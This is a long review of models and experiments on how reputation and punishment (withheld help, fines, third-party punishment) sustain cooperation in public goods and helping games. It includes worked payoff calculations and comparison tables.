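Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, tested the missing strategy by letting 15 strategies compete in a version of the model, including players who contribute but never help. These players couldn't invade a population whose members help only those who have both contributed and helped others. But if helpers looked only at contributions, they could spread, because they received help without giving any. Once they were common, nobody received help, contributing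 no longer brought a reward, and defectors took over.

Fowler was right that the 2004 model omitted an important type of free rider, but including it doesn't change the result, because Shunners check both records. However, the objection does rule out a simpler arrangement in which people reward contributors regardless of how those contributors treat others.

### What the threat can enforce

The condition for holding off Defectors doesn't include the group benefit B, because a Defector receives the same share of it as everyone else. Panchanathan and Boyd point out that withheld help can therefore enforce even a harmful practice, as long as members lose less by following it than they gain from mutual aid. In the example, a group could require each member to burn 15 units. Members would then get 2.9 units instead of the 17.9 they would get from mutual aid alone, but anyone who refused would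 get nothing. Boyd and Richerson's endless chain of fines can also enforce harmful practices.

People may also enforce contributions that benefit only some of those affected. Schnell and Muthukrishna divide a large population into local groups. Everyone can contribute to a global project that benefits the whole population or to a local one that benefits only their own group. Mutual aid takes place within local groups.

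Suppose there are five local groups, and each person gives up the same amount whether they contribute globally or locally. Each person receives 3 units if everyone contributes to the global project and 2 if everyone contributes locally. When one group switches to its local project, its members get 2 units from it and still get 2.4 from the other four groups' global contributions, for a total of 4.4. The other groups then have the same reason to switch, and everyone ends up with 2. Global cooperation survives only if it gives each person more than the five local projects' returns combined, which here is 10 units.

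Withheld help can't prevent this, because the members of the group that switched all help one another and don't depend on outsiders. Schnell and Muthukrishna compare the result to corruption, in which friends and relatives cooperate at the expense of a larger society. They expect global cooperation to do better if people often deal with members of other groups or move between groups.

### How Shunners could become common

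A population of Defectors is stable too, so Shunners need some way to start spreading. One possibility is that people end up in groups with others of their own type more often than by chance. The table shows how strong this tendency must be for a few Shunners to spread, on a scale from 0 for random groups to 1 for groups of a single type. Full siblings have a value of 0.5. The figures follow from the model's payoffs with B = 10 and C = 5, in large groups without errors.

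| Average length of mutual aid | To invade Defectors | To invade Reciprocators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 periods | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 100 periods | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Against Defectors, a modest tendency is enough, and the longer mutual aid lasts, the weaker it can be. But Panchanathan and Boyd think mutual aid more likely evolved first, without any link to group projects. People who live this way, whom they call Reciprocators, help anybody who has helped others, but don't contribute to group projects or care who does.

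A lone Shunner does badly in such a population. It contributes, then refuses to help the Reciprocators because none of them have contributed. The Reciprocators ignore contributions when deciding whom to help, so they treat the refusal as unjustified and stop helping the Shunner. Over 20 periods, the Shunner receives about 2 units of help and pays 5 to contribute, while each Reciprocator gains 20. The gap widens if mutual aid lasts longer.

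In randomly formed groups, Shunners with these payoffs would spread only after reaching about a third of the population. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that Shunners could pass such a threshold within a group by chance, or that groups of Shunners could displace less successful groups. Their model includes neither process, so it explains how withholding help could maintain contributions but not how the practice began.

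### An experiment with two alternating games

Laboratory evidence for the idea came before the model. In *Human Cooperative Behavior*, Semmann (2003) describes an experiment he ran with Manfred Milinski and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck and published in 2002. In the experiment, 114 first-year students played in 19 groups of six under made-up names.

In the public goods rounds, each player could put DM 2.50 into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided among the six. Each contribution returned 83 pfennigs to the contributor, so its net cost was DM 1.67. In the helping rounds, each player decided whether to pay DM 2.50 to give another player DM 4, after seeing that player's past decisions in both games. Players were paired so that no one could return a favour or a refusal to the same person. Contributing therefore paid for itself if it prevented, on average, at least 0.42 later refusals.

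Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public goods rounds and then eight helping rounds. Their contributions fell over the first eight rounds, as they usually do, although the experimenters had said at the start that there would be two games. In the alternating groups, contributions stayed high, and players earned significantly more from the public good. Players who had just withheld a contribution were also significantly more likely to be refused help in the next helping round.

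All the groups finished with four public goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of them that no more helping rounds would follow, and contributions in those groups fell. The other groups weren't told this and kept contributing, so the prospect of needing help was enough to sustain contributions, at least for four rounds.

A later experiment, which Milinski reviews, gave each player two names. Only one appeared in the helping rounds, so what a player did under the other name had no effect on their reputation there. Twenty groups of six played public goods rounds under both names, with half the groups using the reverse order. Players contributed much more under the name that appeared in the helping rounds.

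In the 2002 experiment, the people who refused help were in the free rider's own group and had lost money themselves, so they might have been retaliating rather than responding to reputation. Semmann addressed this by having pairs of groups play the public goods game separately and then exchanging some players for the helping rounds. Players gave as much weight to a reputation from the other group as to one from their own, so people whom the free rider hadn't harmed also refused to help.

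These experiments support the model's prediction that linking the two games motivates contributions. They can't establish whether Shunners would persist over many generations. Also, participants who count justified refusals against the refuser aren't following the Shunners' rules.

### When players must judge a whole group

If there is no separate helping game, players can't withhold help from a defector without also hurting the cooperators in the group. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reputation can still sustain cooperation in this setting.

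They concentrate on groups of three, which form at random in a large population where everybody agrees on who has a good reputation. A strategy determines whether a player contributes, given their own reputation and those of the other two. A social norm assigns the player a new reputation based on the same information and the player's action. There are 64 possible strategies and 4,096 possible norms.

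With a multiplier of 2 and 2% error rates, Wei and colleagues found 656 evolutionarily stable combinations that sustain at least some cooperation. With a multiplier of 1.1, only 128 of these remained, which also had the highest payoffs. The 128 share a principle that they summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both the others have good reputations. If exactly one has a bad reputation, a player in good standing does not contribute and remains in good standing.

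Suppose, for example, that three players can each contribute 1 unit, the pot doubles and nobody makes mistakes. If all three contribute, each gains 1 unit. A player who holds back gains 1.33 units instead but gets a bad reputation. In the next round, the two players in good standing hold back, and the defector must contribute alone to regain a good reputation, losing 0.33 units. Without the defection, the player would have gained 1 unit in that round too, so defecting brings in an extra 0.33 units and then loses the player 1.33. By the same calculation, a single defection is unprofitable at any multiplier above 1, which helps explain why these combinations survive when the pot barely grows.

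Each of the innocent players earns 0.67 units in that second round instead of 1. If the defector never contributes again, neither the innocent players nor the defector earn anything when they meet. Holding back also benefits the player who does it, as it does for Shunners. A contributor gets back only 0.67 units of each unit contributed, so holding back saves 0.33 units per unit withheld and doesn't harm the player's reputation.

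The principle depends on people approving of justified refusals, and Milinski's students did not. Wei and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge players' actions. Both tended to approve of contributing and disapprove of holding back, regardless of the other players' reputations. Even when given hints about the value of punishing defectors, they accepted holding back because of a single bad player in only a minority of cases.

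A population can also get stuck if bad reputations are too hard to lose. This can happen in 12 of the 128 combinations, where players in bad standing can't recover, or can recover only in groups that are rare when most people have bad reputations. If the share of players in good standing then falls below a tipping point, nearly everybody ends up in bad standing and cooperation ends. Wei and colleagues found no equivalent in pairwise models, where the long-run share of good reputations doesn't depend on its starting point. The problem disappears if mistaken bad reputations aren't much more common than mistaken good ones, because the occasional player with an undeserved good reputation gives others somebody to cooperate with and so a chance to recover.

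Larger groups seem to need more tolerance. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models 60 people playing in groups of ten. People form their own opinions of one another, see 90% of the games they aren't in, and misread 5% of the actions they see. They treat a group as good if a large enough share of its other members seem good to them. The team tested eight norms that sustain cooperation in pairs, setting followers of each norm against players who always contribute and players who never do.

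For all eight norms, a moderate threshold sustained cooperation best. With a low threshold, a group that includes several free riders still counts as good, so people keep contributing and the free riders profit. With a high threshold, people refuse to contribute so often that observers can't tell a justified refusal from free riding. At a threshold of 90%, followers of four of the norms had a good opinion of more than 70% of the players who never contributed. This happened because those norms let a person in bad standing regain a good reputation by refusing to contribute to a bad group, and almost every group counted as bad.

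With the best threshold, four of the norms sustained some cooperation even when contributors got back less than half of each unit they put in. Without reputations, contributing was advantageous only if they got back at least 1.18 units per unit. This figure is above 1 because, in a population of 60, a contribution also noticeably raises the earnings of the contributor's competitors.

The 2026 principle is much stricter, since one bad player is enough to stop cooperation. The difference probably comes from group size and from whether people agree about reputations. Suppose nobody is defecting, but each player wrongly thinks badly of 5% of the others. In a group of three, a player would think well of both others about 90% of the time. In a group of ten, a player would think well of all nine others only 63% of the time, so a player who cooperated only when everyone else seemed good would refuse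 in more than a third of games.

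## Count what a punisher gains from being seen to punish

Fining can last only if the punisher benefits from it, and the most obvious source of that benefit is the people who see the fine or hear about it. They may be afraid to cheat someone who fines cheats, or they may take the fine as a sign of good character, trust the punisher more and treat them better. Most models of the fear effect cover victims who punish on their own behalf, while most studies of trust cover bystanders who punish.

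### How a reputation for punishing deters cheats

Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, showed that fear of punishment can sustain cooperation even when players have very little information. Suppose each of two players can pay $1 to give the other $3, and a player who receives nothing can then pay $1 to take $2 from the other. If everyone gives, punishers and non-punishers earn the same, so their shares of the population drift by chance. Once fewer than half the players would punish, a defector saves $1 by not giving and expects to lose less than $1 in fines, so defectors take over.

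Now suppose that 10% of the time, a player who would otherwise give finds out that the other player never punishes, and so keeps the dollar. A non-punisher then loses 30 cents on average per meeting with a giver, while a punisher loses nothing. A punisher still pays $1 for every defector they meet, so punishing is better as long as defectors make up less than about 23% of the population. If givers find out only 1% of the time, that threshold falls to about 3%. However small the chance of being found out, punishers have an advantage when defectors are rare enough.

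Reputation protects punishers who are already common but does much less for the first few. Without it, givers who punish must start as more than two thirds of the population to displace defectors who don't punish. The threshold falls to about 56% if givers recognise non-punishers 10% of the time, and defectors recognise punishers 10% of the time and give to avoid the fine. When Sigmund and colleagues replaced the fines with rewards for givers, the population never settled down.

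*The evolution of punishment through reputation* (dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind, 2011) showed mathematically that punishing can benefit the punisher in the long run only if it affects their reputation in a way that brings more help later. In simulations with up to 40 strategies, some of which punished cooperators, punishment of defectors still evolved. The same team tested the idea on people in *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (2013), using a helping game with observers. In that experiment, punishers received help more often, which made up for the whole cost of punishing.

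Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite*, objected that the mathematical part of the 2011 work left out antisocial punishment and let players react only to each other's last action. In their model, one player in each pair can help the other, who can then pay to fine the first. Some players are opportunists, who help if they know that the other player fines defectors and keep their money if they know that the other player doesn't. When they know nothing about the other player, some opportunists help and some don't.

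Suppose that everyone is an opportunist who defects when in doubt, and that one player starts fining defectors. With probability λ, the other player knows this and helps, so the punisher gains b. Otherwise, the other player defects and the punisher pays α. Punishing pays if λb is greater than (1 − λ)α, which means

λ > α/(α + b).

If b is 4 and α is 1, potential helpers have to recognise the punisher more than 20% of the time. In a large population, the size of the fine hardly matters, as long as it exceeds the cost of helping.

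Until somebody punishes, an opportunist who defects when in doubt earns the same as any other defector, so opportunists can become common by chance. Punishers can then enter even if they are rare. Hilbe and Traulsen worked out the long-run result for a population of 80 in which people reliably copy whoever earns more. The population never cooperated if λ was just below the threshold, but if λ was just above it, the population consisted of cooperators who punished defectors about 90% of the time.

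Cooperation broke down when people became too trusting. People who help everybody can replace opportunists by chance, and non-punishers then no longer lose anything by being lenient. Once non-punishers have also spread by chance, defectors can spread too.

Players don't benefit from fining cooperators in this model, because opportunists don't help people who do it. Hilbe and Traulsen therefore attribute the antisocial punishment that evolved in some earlier models to anonymity. They think that antisocial punishment in experiments with repeated rounds may be retaliation. In their model, most players still evolved to fine defectors even when each fine cost the punisher as much as the target, as it would if targets always retaliated.

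### Paying to find out who punishes

Players in these models get their information without giving up any payoff. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021), they have to give some up. One player owns something that another can take. Suppose that it is worth 1. If the owner yields, the taker keeps it, and if the owner fights, both end up with a loss of 1. Before deciding, a potential taker can give up 0.2 to check how the owner has behaved in the past.

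Checking is worthwhile only if between 20% and 80% of owners fight. If fewer fight, it is better to take from everybody, and if more fight, it is better to leave everybody alone. When nearly all owners fight, nobody checks, so an owner who wouldn't fight is as safe as one who would. Successful deterrence is therefore never evolutionarily stable in the model, no matter how easy checking is.

Deterrence can last even if checking reveals only what an owner did last time. Owners who wouldn't fight may become more common by chance, but once they exceed 20%, checking becomes worthwhile again and people start taking from them, so owners who fight regain the advantage. When checking reduces a player's payoff only slightly, most starting points lead to a population in which nobody takes anything and most owners would fight if somebody tried.

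More detailed information has the opposite effect. If people can find out how often each owner fights, owners do best by fighting just often enough to make taking unprofitable, which is half the time in this example. Soon all owners fight about equally often, so people learn nothing by checking and stop doing it. Owners then no longer gain from a tough reputation, and taking spreads.

Berger and De Silva think gossip makes reputations easy to check in real communities. Their result still limits the deterrence argument, because a reputation for punishing is valuable only while some people don't have one.

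### In a group, everyone shares the gain

When a player in a public goods game contributes because they are afraid to defect, every member of the group gets a share of the money, whereas in a pair only the punisher benefits from the other player's fear.

dos Santos and Wedekind (2015), in *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation*, simulated 500 players who formed new groups at random for each game. Players decided whether to contribute by looking at the others' reputations. In one version, people had a reputation for contributing or not contributing, and in another, for fining defectors or letting them off. Players could pay for fines in both versions.

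In the €1 game with €3 fines, a player who sees one punisher in the group avoids a €3 fine by contributing, at a net cost of 50 cents, and so gains €2.50. In general, the gain is β − c(1 − r/n). A selfish player who sees a contributor but no punisher has no reason to contribute, because contributing still loses 50 cents.

Being seen to punish also lets a lone punisher make a profit, even though groups break up after every game. Suppose all players contribute only if they see a punisher among the others. In the first game, the lone punisher pays €3 to fine three defectors. In every later game, the others in the punisher's group contribute. The punisher doesn't, because he sees no other punisher, and gains €1.50 per game. Two more games recover the €3, and after five games in total the punisher is €3 ahead. In Boyd and Richerson's model, a punisher had to stay with the same group to benefit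 from its improvement, but here the punisher's reputation carries over to new groups.

The other three gain 50 cents in each of these games without punishing anybody, so the second-order free-rider problem returns once most groups contain a punisher. In the simulations, cooperation sometimes collapsed much as it does in Hilbe and Traulsen's model. Punishers who always contributed replaced the cautious players, then contributors who never punished replaced the punishers, and finally defectors took over.

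Cooperation also became less common as groups grew, whichever kind of reputation people used, but a reputation for punishing sustained more cooperation. Hilbe and Traulsen likewise found that larger groups need better information about who punishes. Hauert (2005) is more optimistic in *Reward & Punishment*, which extends the 2001 model to groups of ten. Punishing cooperators seemed to take over from a wider range of starting points in these groups than in pairs.

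The 2015 comparison doesn't establish that fines beat withheld help. In its model, players who hold back in a group of defectors get the same bad reputation as free riders, and players have no separate exchange of help from which they could exclude a defector. Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners have both a finer reputation system and a separate exchange of help.

### Why anyone would trust a punisher

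Bystanders who fine a defector haven't lost anything, so their reason to want a tough reputation is less obvious. Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand proposed in 2016 that punishing someone who wronged a stranger can signal that the punisher is trustworthy. The signal is believable if trustworthy people give up less, on balance, by punishing than other people do.

Suppose being trusted is worth 5 to anyone. Someone who expects to deal honestly with the same community for years benefits from having fewer cheats in it, so that person might lose only 3 by punishing, before counting the gain from being trusted. Someone who plans to cheat people and move on might lose 7. Only the honest person would punish, so observers would be right to trust punishers.

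The signal is weaker when the punisher could have helped the victim instead. People may impose a fine out of spite or to get ahead of the target, but those motives are less likely to explain helping.

In a newer paper, *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency*, Ozaki and Ihara (2025) model whether a good reputation can compensate bystanders for punishing. In each round, one player can help a second, and a third can fine the first for refusing. Players earn a good reputation by helping, and image scorers help only those who have one. Punishing image scorers also fine anyone who refuses to help a person of good reputation, and doing so earns them a good reputation too.

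Suppose that helping costs 10 and gives the recipient 15, that a fine costs 10 and takes 20 from its target, and that another round follows 90% of the time. Image scorers who don't punish do better than defectors only if they make up at least 89% of a population containing just those two types. Image scorers who punish need to make up only about 48%. Their fines hurt defectors directly, and punishers who have lost their good reputation can regain it by fining someone, without waiting for a chance to help.

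In that model, everybody approves of punishers from the start. Ozaki and Ihara also ran simulations in which this approval was a trait that could spread or die out. Approval and punishment spread together and helped populations start cooperating, but they didn't make cooperation last longer. If anything, they shortened it, because people kept giving up some of their own payoff to punish accidental failures to help.

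Approval of punishers spreads only while punishing is a sign of helpfulness. When some people help readily and others don't, those who punish tend to be the helpful ones, so it makes sense to favour them. Once almost everybody helps, punishers are no more helpful than anyone else. Similarly, fighting does little to distinguish Berger and De Silva's owners from one another when nearly all of them fight.

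### Do people reward punishers?

*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) tested the trust argument on 2,253 people recruited online. One player could split 50 cents equally with another person or keep 45 cents and give 5. Some bystanders, who had 50 cents each, could spend up to 45 cents on fining an unfair player, who lost one cent for each cent spent. Other bystanders could instead spend the money on helping the person who had received only 5 cents.

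Some of the bystanders then played a trust game with a newcomer, who could send them up to 30 cents. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the bystander decided how much to return. In some sessions the newcomer knew nothing about the bystander's earlier decision, in others the newcomer knew it, and in others the newcomer knew it and could also choose between two bystanders.

Bystanders spent more on both fines and help if the newcomer would find out. The prospect of being chosen had no clear further effect, so bystanders didn't compete to spend the most. But newcomers preferred bystanders who had spent more, and sent them more money. Newcomers were right to do so, because those bystanders were also more trustworthy.

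Punishing was a weaker signal of trustworthiness than helping. Newcomers preferred the bigger spender more strongly when the money had gone on help, and bystanders who didn't help were more likely to be untrustworthy than bystanders who didn't punish. About 58% of the people who could punish spent nothing, and the average spent was 9 cents. A punisher who returned half the tripled money would need an extra 6 cents from the newcomer to recover the 9 cents.

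Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, found larger rewards in a setting closer to politics. Participants could sign real petitions, such as one asking a university to fire a professor over racist comments. Other participants from the same party then had 50 cents to share with them, and gave signers about 15 percentage points more of this money than non-signers, a difference of roughly 8 cents. Strong partisans gave signers 21 or 22 points more, and weak partisans about 12.

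The participants also rated signers as much more loyal to the cause, so part of the reward was probably for taking the right side. A punisher can't count on that part from people who disagree about who did wrong. Signing also cost no money, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such rewards would cover what a punisher pays to fine someone.

The strongest evidence against a reputational gain from punishing in the public goods game comes from Li and Mifune (2023), *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*. They asked 240 Japanese students to read about a group of four in which three players contributed 1,000 yen each and one kept the money. One contributor then spent 500 yen to take 1,500 from the free rider. The students rated this punisher as less trustworthy, likeable and kind than the contributors who hadn't punished, and were less willing to help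 the punisher.

In a second study, with 602 participants, the punisher was an outsider who hadn't played the public goods game, and people still preferred an outsider who didn't punish. This makes it less likely that the students in the first study were reacting to a punisher who seemed vengeful. But when the outsider punished a defector in a two-person prisoner's dilemma, people preferred the punisher. Li and Mifune had expected the free rider's motive to explain the difference between the games, since people may hold back out of greed or out of fear that others will. They varied whether the free rider chose before or after the others, but the order made no difference.

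Participants judged imaginary people with no money at stake, so they might act differently towards a real punisher. Still, the result fits Milinski's report that justified punishment doesn't improve a player's reputation in group experiments. The evidence that people trust punishers comes mostly from disputes between two people and may not apply to free riding in groups.

Some punishers may also benefit more than others from being seen to punish. *Both Loved and Feared* reports that people see third-party punishers as formidable and likeable, but suggests that only dominant individuals may get these benefits.

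### Whom people bother to punish

If people punish to uphold their group's norms, they should punish anyone who breaks them, whoever the victim was, and then refuse to cooperate with that person. If they punish to get better treatment for themselves, they should punish only the defectors they still want to deal with, and stop dealing with the others.

Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, tested these competing predictions in two experiments with 93 and 119 students. The students learned how a partner had treated them and other people, then decided whether to trust the partner. They could punish a partner who betrayed that trust, and afterwards they could choose whether to cooperate.

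Where the two theories made different predictions, the students behaved as the theory based on self-interest predicted. They cooperated more with defectors they had punished than with those they hadn't. They used a partner's reputation to judge their own risk of being cheated, and avoided spending money to reform defectors who were a danger only to others.

These students treated punishment as an investment in a relationship, but it may not be a very good one. Batistoni and colleagues note that in experiments, people who are punished seldom become more cooperative towards the punisher. Krasnow and colleagues argue against this kind of objection that a bargaining strategy can be worthwhile without always succeeding. They also accept that people may have both motives. Their experiments concern dealings between two people, where the victim can walk away, which is harder in a group that shares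 a pot.

### Reputation that makes fines unnecessary

Reputation can also help punishers by reducing the number of defectors they have to fine. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021) examines this in Hauert and colleagues' game, which players can decline to join. Punishers did well in that game because players could fine only those who failed to contribute. David Rand and Martin Nowak had found in 2011 that punishers lose this advantage if anybody can fine anybody.

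Podder and colleagues first reproduced that result. Without fines or reputations, players contributed about 20% of the time, defected about 20% of the time and stayed out about half the time. Allowing every kind of fine, including antisocial punishment, made contributions even rarer.

Each player then got a reputation based on their last action in the game. Contributors always got +1, while defectors and people who stayed out got 0 or −1, depending on the norm. Players could base their decisions on the average reputation of the others in their group. Fining somebody didn't affect a player's reputation, so in this model nobody rewarded punishers.

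Without fines, the most successful norm gave a score of +1 to contributors, 0 to people who stayed out and −1 to defectors, and contributions rose to about 40%. Suppose a player takes part only if the others' average score is above 0. One contributor and two people who usually stay out average +1/3, so the player joins and contributes. One contributor and two defectors average −1/3, so the player stays out and the defectors have one fewer person to exploit. If the norm treated staying out as worse than defecting, the second group would have the positive average and the player would join the defectors instead.

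When Podder and colleagues allowed fines as well, cooperation reached high levels under every norm except the one that judged staying out more harshly than defecting. Most players based their decisions on reputation. They fined defectors much less often than before, and antisocial punishment almost disappeared. Since players can avoid a bad group by staying out, they have less need to pay to fine others. This depends on players being able to stay out and on everyone knowing everyone's reputation without error.

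### Who can collect

When a fine makes a defector behave better, only people who will deal with that defector again benefit. This may be reason enough for a victim in a continuing relationship to punish, even if nobody is watching. Other victims gain nothing from the improvement, and a bystander gains only if the defector might otherwise have cheated that bystander next.

Fear of a punisher affects more people, because it extends to anyone who hears about the fine. It can benefit victims who punish a defector they never meet again, provided that their future partners recognise them often enough. It may also benefit bystanders who punish, if people assume that someone who punishes on a stranger's behalf would also punish on their own behalf. But the deterrence models above don't test that assumption, because they give players a reputation for punishing people who cheated them. In a public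 goods game, the rest of the group also benefits from this fear, so each member has less reason to be the one who punishes.

Trust is the gain that best suits bystanders, since a victim's fine can look like revenge, but it is also the least certain gain. Observers have rewarded bystanders for punishing in two-person disputes, but they prefer people who help, and they may think worse of anyone who punishes a free rider in a group. Strangers in the street don't seem to reward punishers at all. A bystander's fine in a public goods game is therefore the least likely to earn back its cost, unless the bystander belongs to a community whose norms clearly approve of it.

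## Compare withholding help with fining people of bad reputation

A bystander who fines someone is most likely to recover the cost in a community that approves of the fine. Ohtsuki and colleagues modelled such communities in 2009, letting players punish someone of bad reputation indirectly by either fining them or refusing to help them.

The model is a two-person helping game, not a public goods game, so nobody contributes to a shared pot. A defector is someone who refuses to help a person of good reputation. The game resembles the mutual-aid stage that Panchanathan and Boyd added to their public goods game, except that players can also impose fines.

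### Three choices and one reputation

In a very large population, two people meet at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can pay c to give the recipient b, refuse to help at no cost, or pay α to take β from the recipient. Everyone learns what the donor did and gives the donor a new reputation, good or bad, according to a shared norm. The recipient's reputation stays the same.

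With probability μ, everyone makes the same mistake and gives the donor the wrong reputation. If μ is 10%, a donor who deserves a good reputation gets one 90% of the time, and a donor who deserves a bad one gets a good one 10% of the time, so behaving well raises the chance of a good reputation by 80 percentage points. In general, it raises that chance by q = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 if people never make mistakes and 0 if reputations are random.

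### What a good reputation is worth

Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, derives the value of a good reputation. A player's reputation changes only when that player is the donor. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient, so on average a player is the recipient once between two turns as the donor. If people refuse to help those of bad reputation, a recipient gains b with a good reputation and nothing with a bad one, so a good reputation is worth b. If people fine those of bad reputation instead, a recipient still gains b with a good reputation but loses β with a bad one, so a good reputation is worth b + β.

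This assumes that a donor's new reputation doesn't depend on the old one. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) drop that assumption in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Suppose that mistakes are rare, that people refuse to help those of bad reputation, and that helping somebody restores a lost reputation only half the time. A bad reputation then lasts longer, and a good one is worth 2b. But people who have lost their reputation have no more reason to help, because helping gives them only a 50% chance of gaining 2b. They still benefit from helping only if b is greater than c.

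### When each punishment is stable

Consider a donor who meets a person of good reputation in a population that punishes by refusing help. Helping costs c and raises the chance of a good reputation by q, which is worth qb. Helping is therefore better than refusing if

q > c/b.

Refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation costs the donor nothing, and if people approve of the refusal, the donor has no reason to do anything else.

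In a population that fines, helping a person of good reputation is better than refusing if q(b + β) is greater than c. The donor must also prefer to fine a person of bad reputation, which costs α, and this requires q(b + β) to be greater than α. Both conditions hold if

q > max(c, α)/(b + β).

The second-order free rider in this model is a donor who helps people of good reputation but doesn't fine those of bad reputation. If b and β are both 2, α is 0.5 and μ is 5%, this donor saves 0.5 each time and loses 3.6 in expected reputation value. Fining can therefore survive without the conformity or the option to leave that it needs in other models.

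Reputations provide these incentives only under suitable norms. A norm in the model assigns the donor a good or bad reputation for each combination of the donor's three possible acts and the recipient's two possible reputations. These six combinations allow 64 possible norms, and Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all of them for rules that are evolutionarily stable and produce full cooperation when nobody makes mistakes.

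| What the donor does | Reputation needed to keep refusing stable | Reputation needed to keep fining stable |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good person | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad person | Good | Bad |
| Fines a bad person | Either | Good |
| Fines a good person | Bad if α < c, otherwise either | Bad if α < c, otherwise either |
| Helps a bad person | Either | Bad if c < α, otherwise either |

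When fining costs less than helping, refusing to help people of bad reputation is stable under four norms, and fining them is stable under two. The two groups of norms differ in how people judge someone who refuses to help a bad person. If people approve of the refusal, nobody has a reason to pay for a fine, because refusing earns the same reputation for free. If they disapprove of it and approve of fining, refusing can't serve as the punishment. Anyone who finds it worthwhile to help good people will then also find it worthwhile to pay α to fine a bad person, because fining costs less than helping and also earns a good reputation.

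In the experiments described earlier, people's judgments were closer to the norms that support fines, at least in dealings between two people. Participants in the experiments Milinski reviewed seldom gave people credit for justified refusals to help, and Li and Mifune's participants preferred an outsider who punished.

### What each punishment costs everyone

When everybody follows a stable rule, everybody deserves a good reputation, and a share 1 − μ of the population has one. The rest have a bad reputation only by mistake. Each meeting with a person of good reputation creates b − c, so over one turn in each role, a player in a population that refuses help earns on average

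(1 − μ)(b − c).

In a population that fines, people of good reputation get the same help, but each meeting with a person of bad reputation also destroys α + β. The average is therefore

(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β).

A population of defectors earns nothing. Wherever refusing to help people of bad reputation is stable, it earns more than either defecting or fining, because it produces as much help as fining without the losses from fines. A population that fines has no defectors, so its fines serve only to deter people from starting to defect, and the threat of refusal already does that when q is greater than c/b.

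Ohtsuki and colleagues work through a case with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. Refusing help is stable when q > 1/2, that is, when people get fewer than a quarter of reputations wrong. Fining is stable when q > 1/4, but it is more profitable than universal defection only when q > 3/7. The table below applies the formulas to several error rates.

| Share of wrong reputations (μ) | q | Average payoff with refusing | Average payoff with fining | Best stable outcome |
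|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.83 | Refusing |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Refusing |
| 27% | 0.46 | Not stable | 0.06 | Fining |
| 30% | 0.40 | Not stable | −0.05 | Defection |
| 40% | 0.20 | Not stable | Not stable | Defection |

Fining is the best choice only when people get between 25% and about 28.6% of reputations wrong. Even then, people earn at most 0.125, compared with 1 in a population that never makes mistakes. At an error rate of 30%, fines keep people cooperating, but everyone would be better off if nobody cooperated or fined anyone.

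If β rises to 2.5, the window disappears. A harsher fine makes cooperation more stable, but it also lowers payoffs more each time it falls on someone with an undeserved bad reputation. The formulas imply that fining can be the best stable outcome only if α + β is less than b + c, which is 3 here.

A milder fine does better than the one in the worked case. With β at about 1.35, fining is the best outcome for q from about 0.30 to 0.50, a range almost three times as wide as in that case, and it earns up to 0.29. So the width of the range depends partly on the size of the fine people choose, but even the best fine earns far less than refusing to help does once people get slightly better information.

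*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) also finds that when reputations are wrong, fines often leave people worse off than if everyone defected. Fines do better when defections go unnoticed or reputations are sometimes unknown.

### Reaching cooperation

Average payoffs at a stable outcome don't determine which outcome a population reaches. Universal defection is stable under every norm, and a population that fines could keep doing so for a long time even if refusing help would give higher payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups, one with a norm of refusing help to people of bad reputation and one with a norm of fining them. People interacted only within their own group, but sometimes compared their payoff with that of someone in the other group and switched groups if the other person's was higher. The norm of refusing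 help quickly took over.

Both of those groups already cooperated. Yu, Chen and Li (2015), in *Social norms, costly punishment and the evolution of cooperation*, studied how a population in the same game comes to cooperate. They set b to 3, c to 2, α to 1, β to 4 and μ to 2%. They then followed the population from every possible starting mix of defectors, people who help everyone, people who refuse to help those of bad reputation and, where the norm allowed it, people who fine those of bad reputation.

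| Approved response to a person of bad reputation | Starting mixes that lead to cooperation | Punishers needed to displace defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing (nobody can fine) | 15% | 69% of the population |
| Refusing or fining | 60% | 39% |
| Fining only | 81% | 18% |

The last column follows from their formulas for populations that contain only defectors and punishers. The punishers refuse help in the top row and impose fines in the others. Fines make cooperation much easier to reach because they lower defectors' payoffs, whereas refusing help only denies defectors a benefit. The figures for starting mixes exaggerate the difference somewhat, because when fines are available, a quarter of the population in an average mix already imposes them.

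When people approve of both responses, fines help establish cooperation and then disappear. People who refuse to help those of bad reputation always have the same reputation as people who fine them, and they save α each time. The population therefore ends up refusing, although many of the mixes of strategies that reach this state would have ended in defection without fines. When people approve only of fining, fines continue and the population earns 0.88 instead of 0.98. Yu and colleagues accept that refusing is better once most people cooperate, but argue that fines help a population reach that point. Fines don't always help, since a norm that demands them can do worse when fining costs more than helping.

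A single punisher cannot spread under any of these norms. Even when the threshold is 18%, punishers must first become fairly common in some other way, and the whole population must already share a norm that rewards them.

### Is punishment a mechanism of its own?

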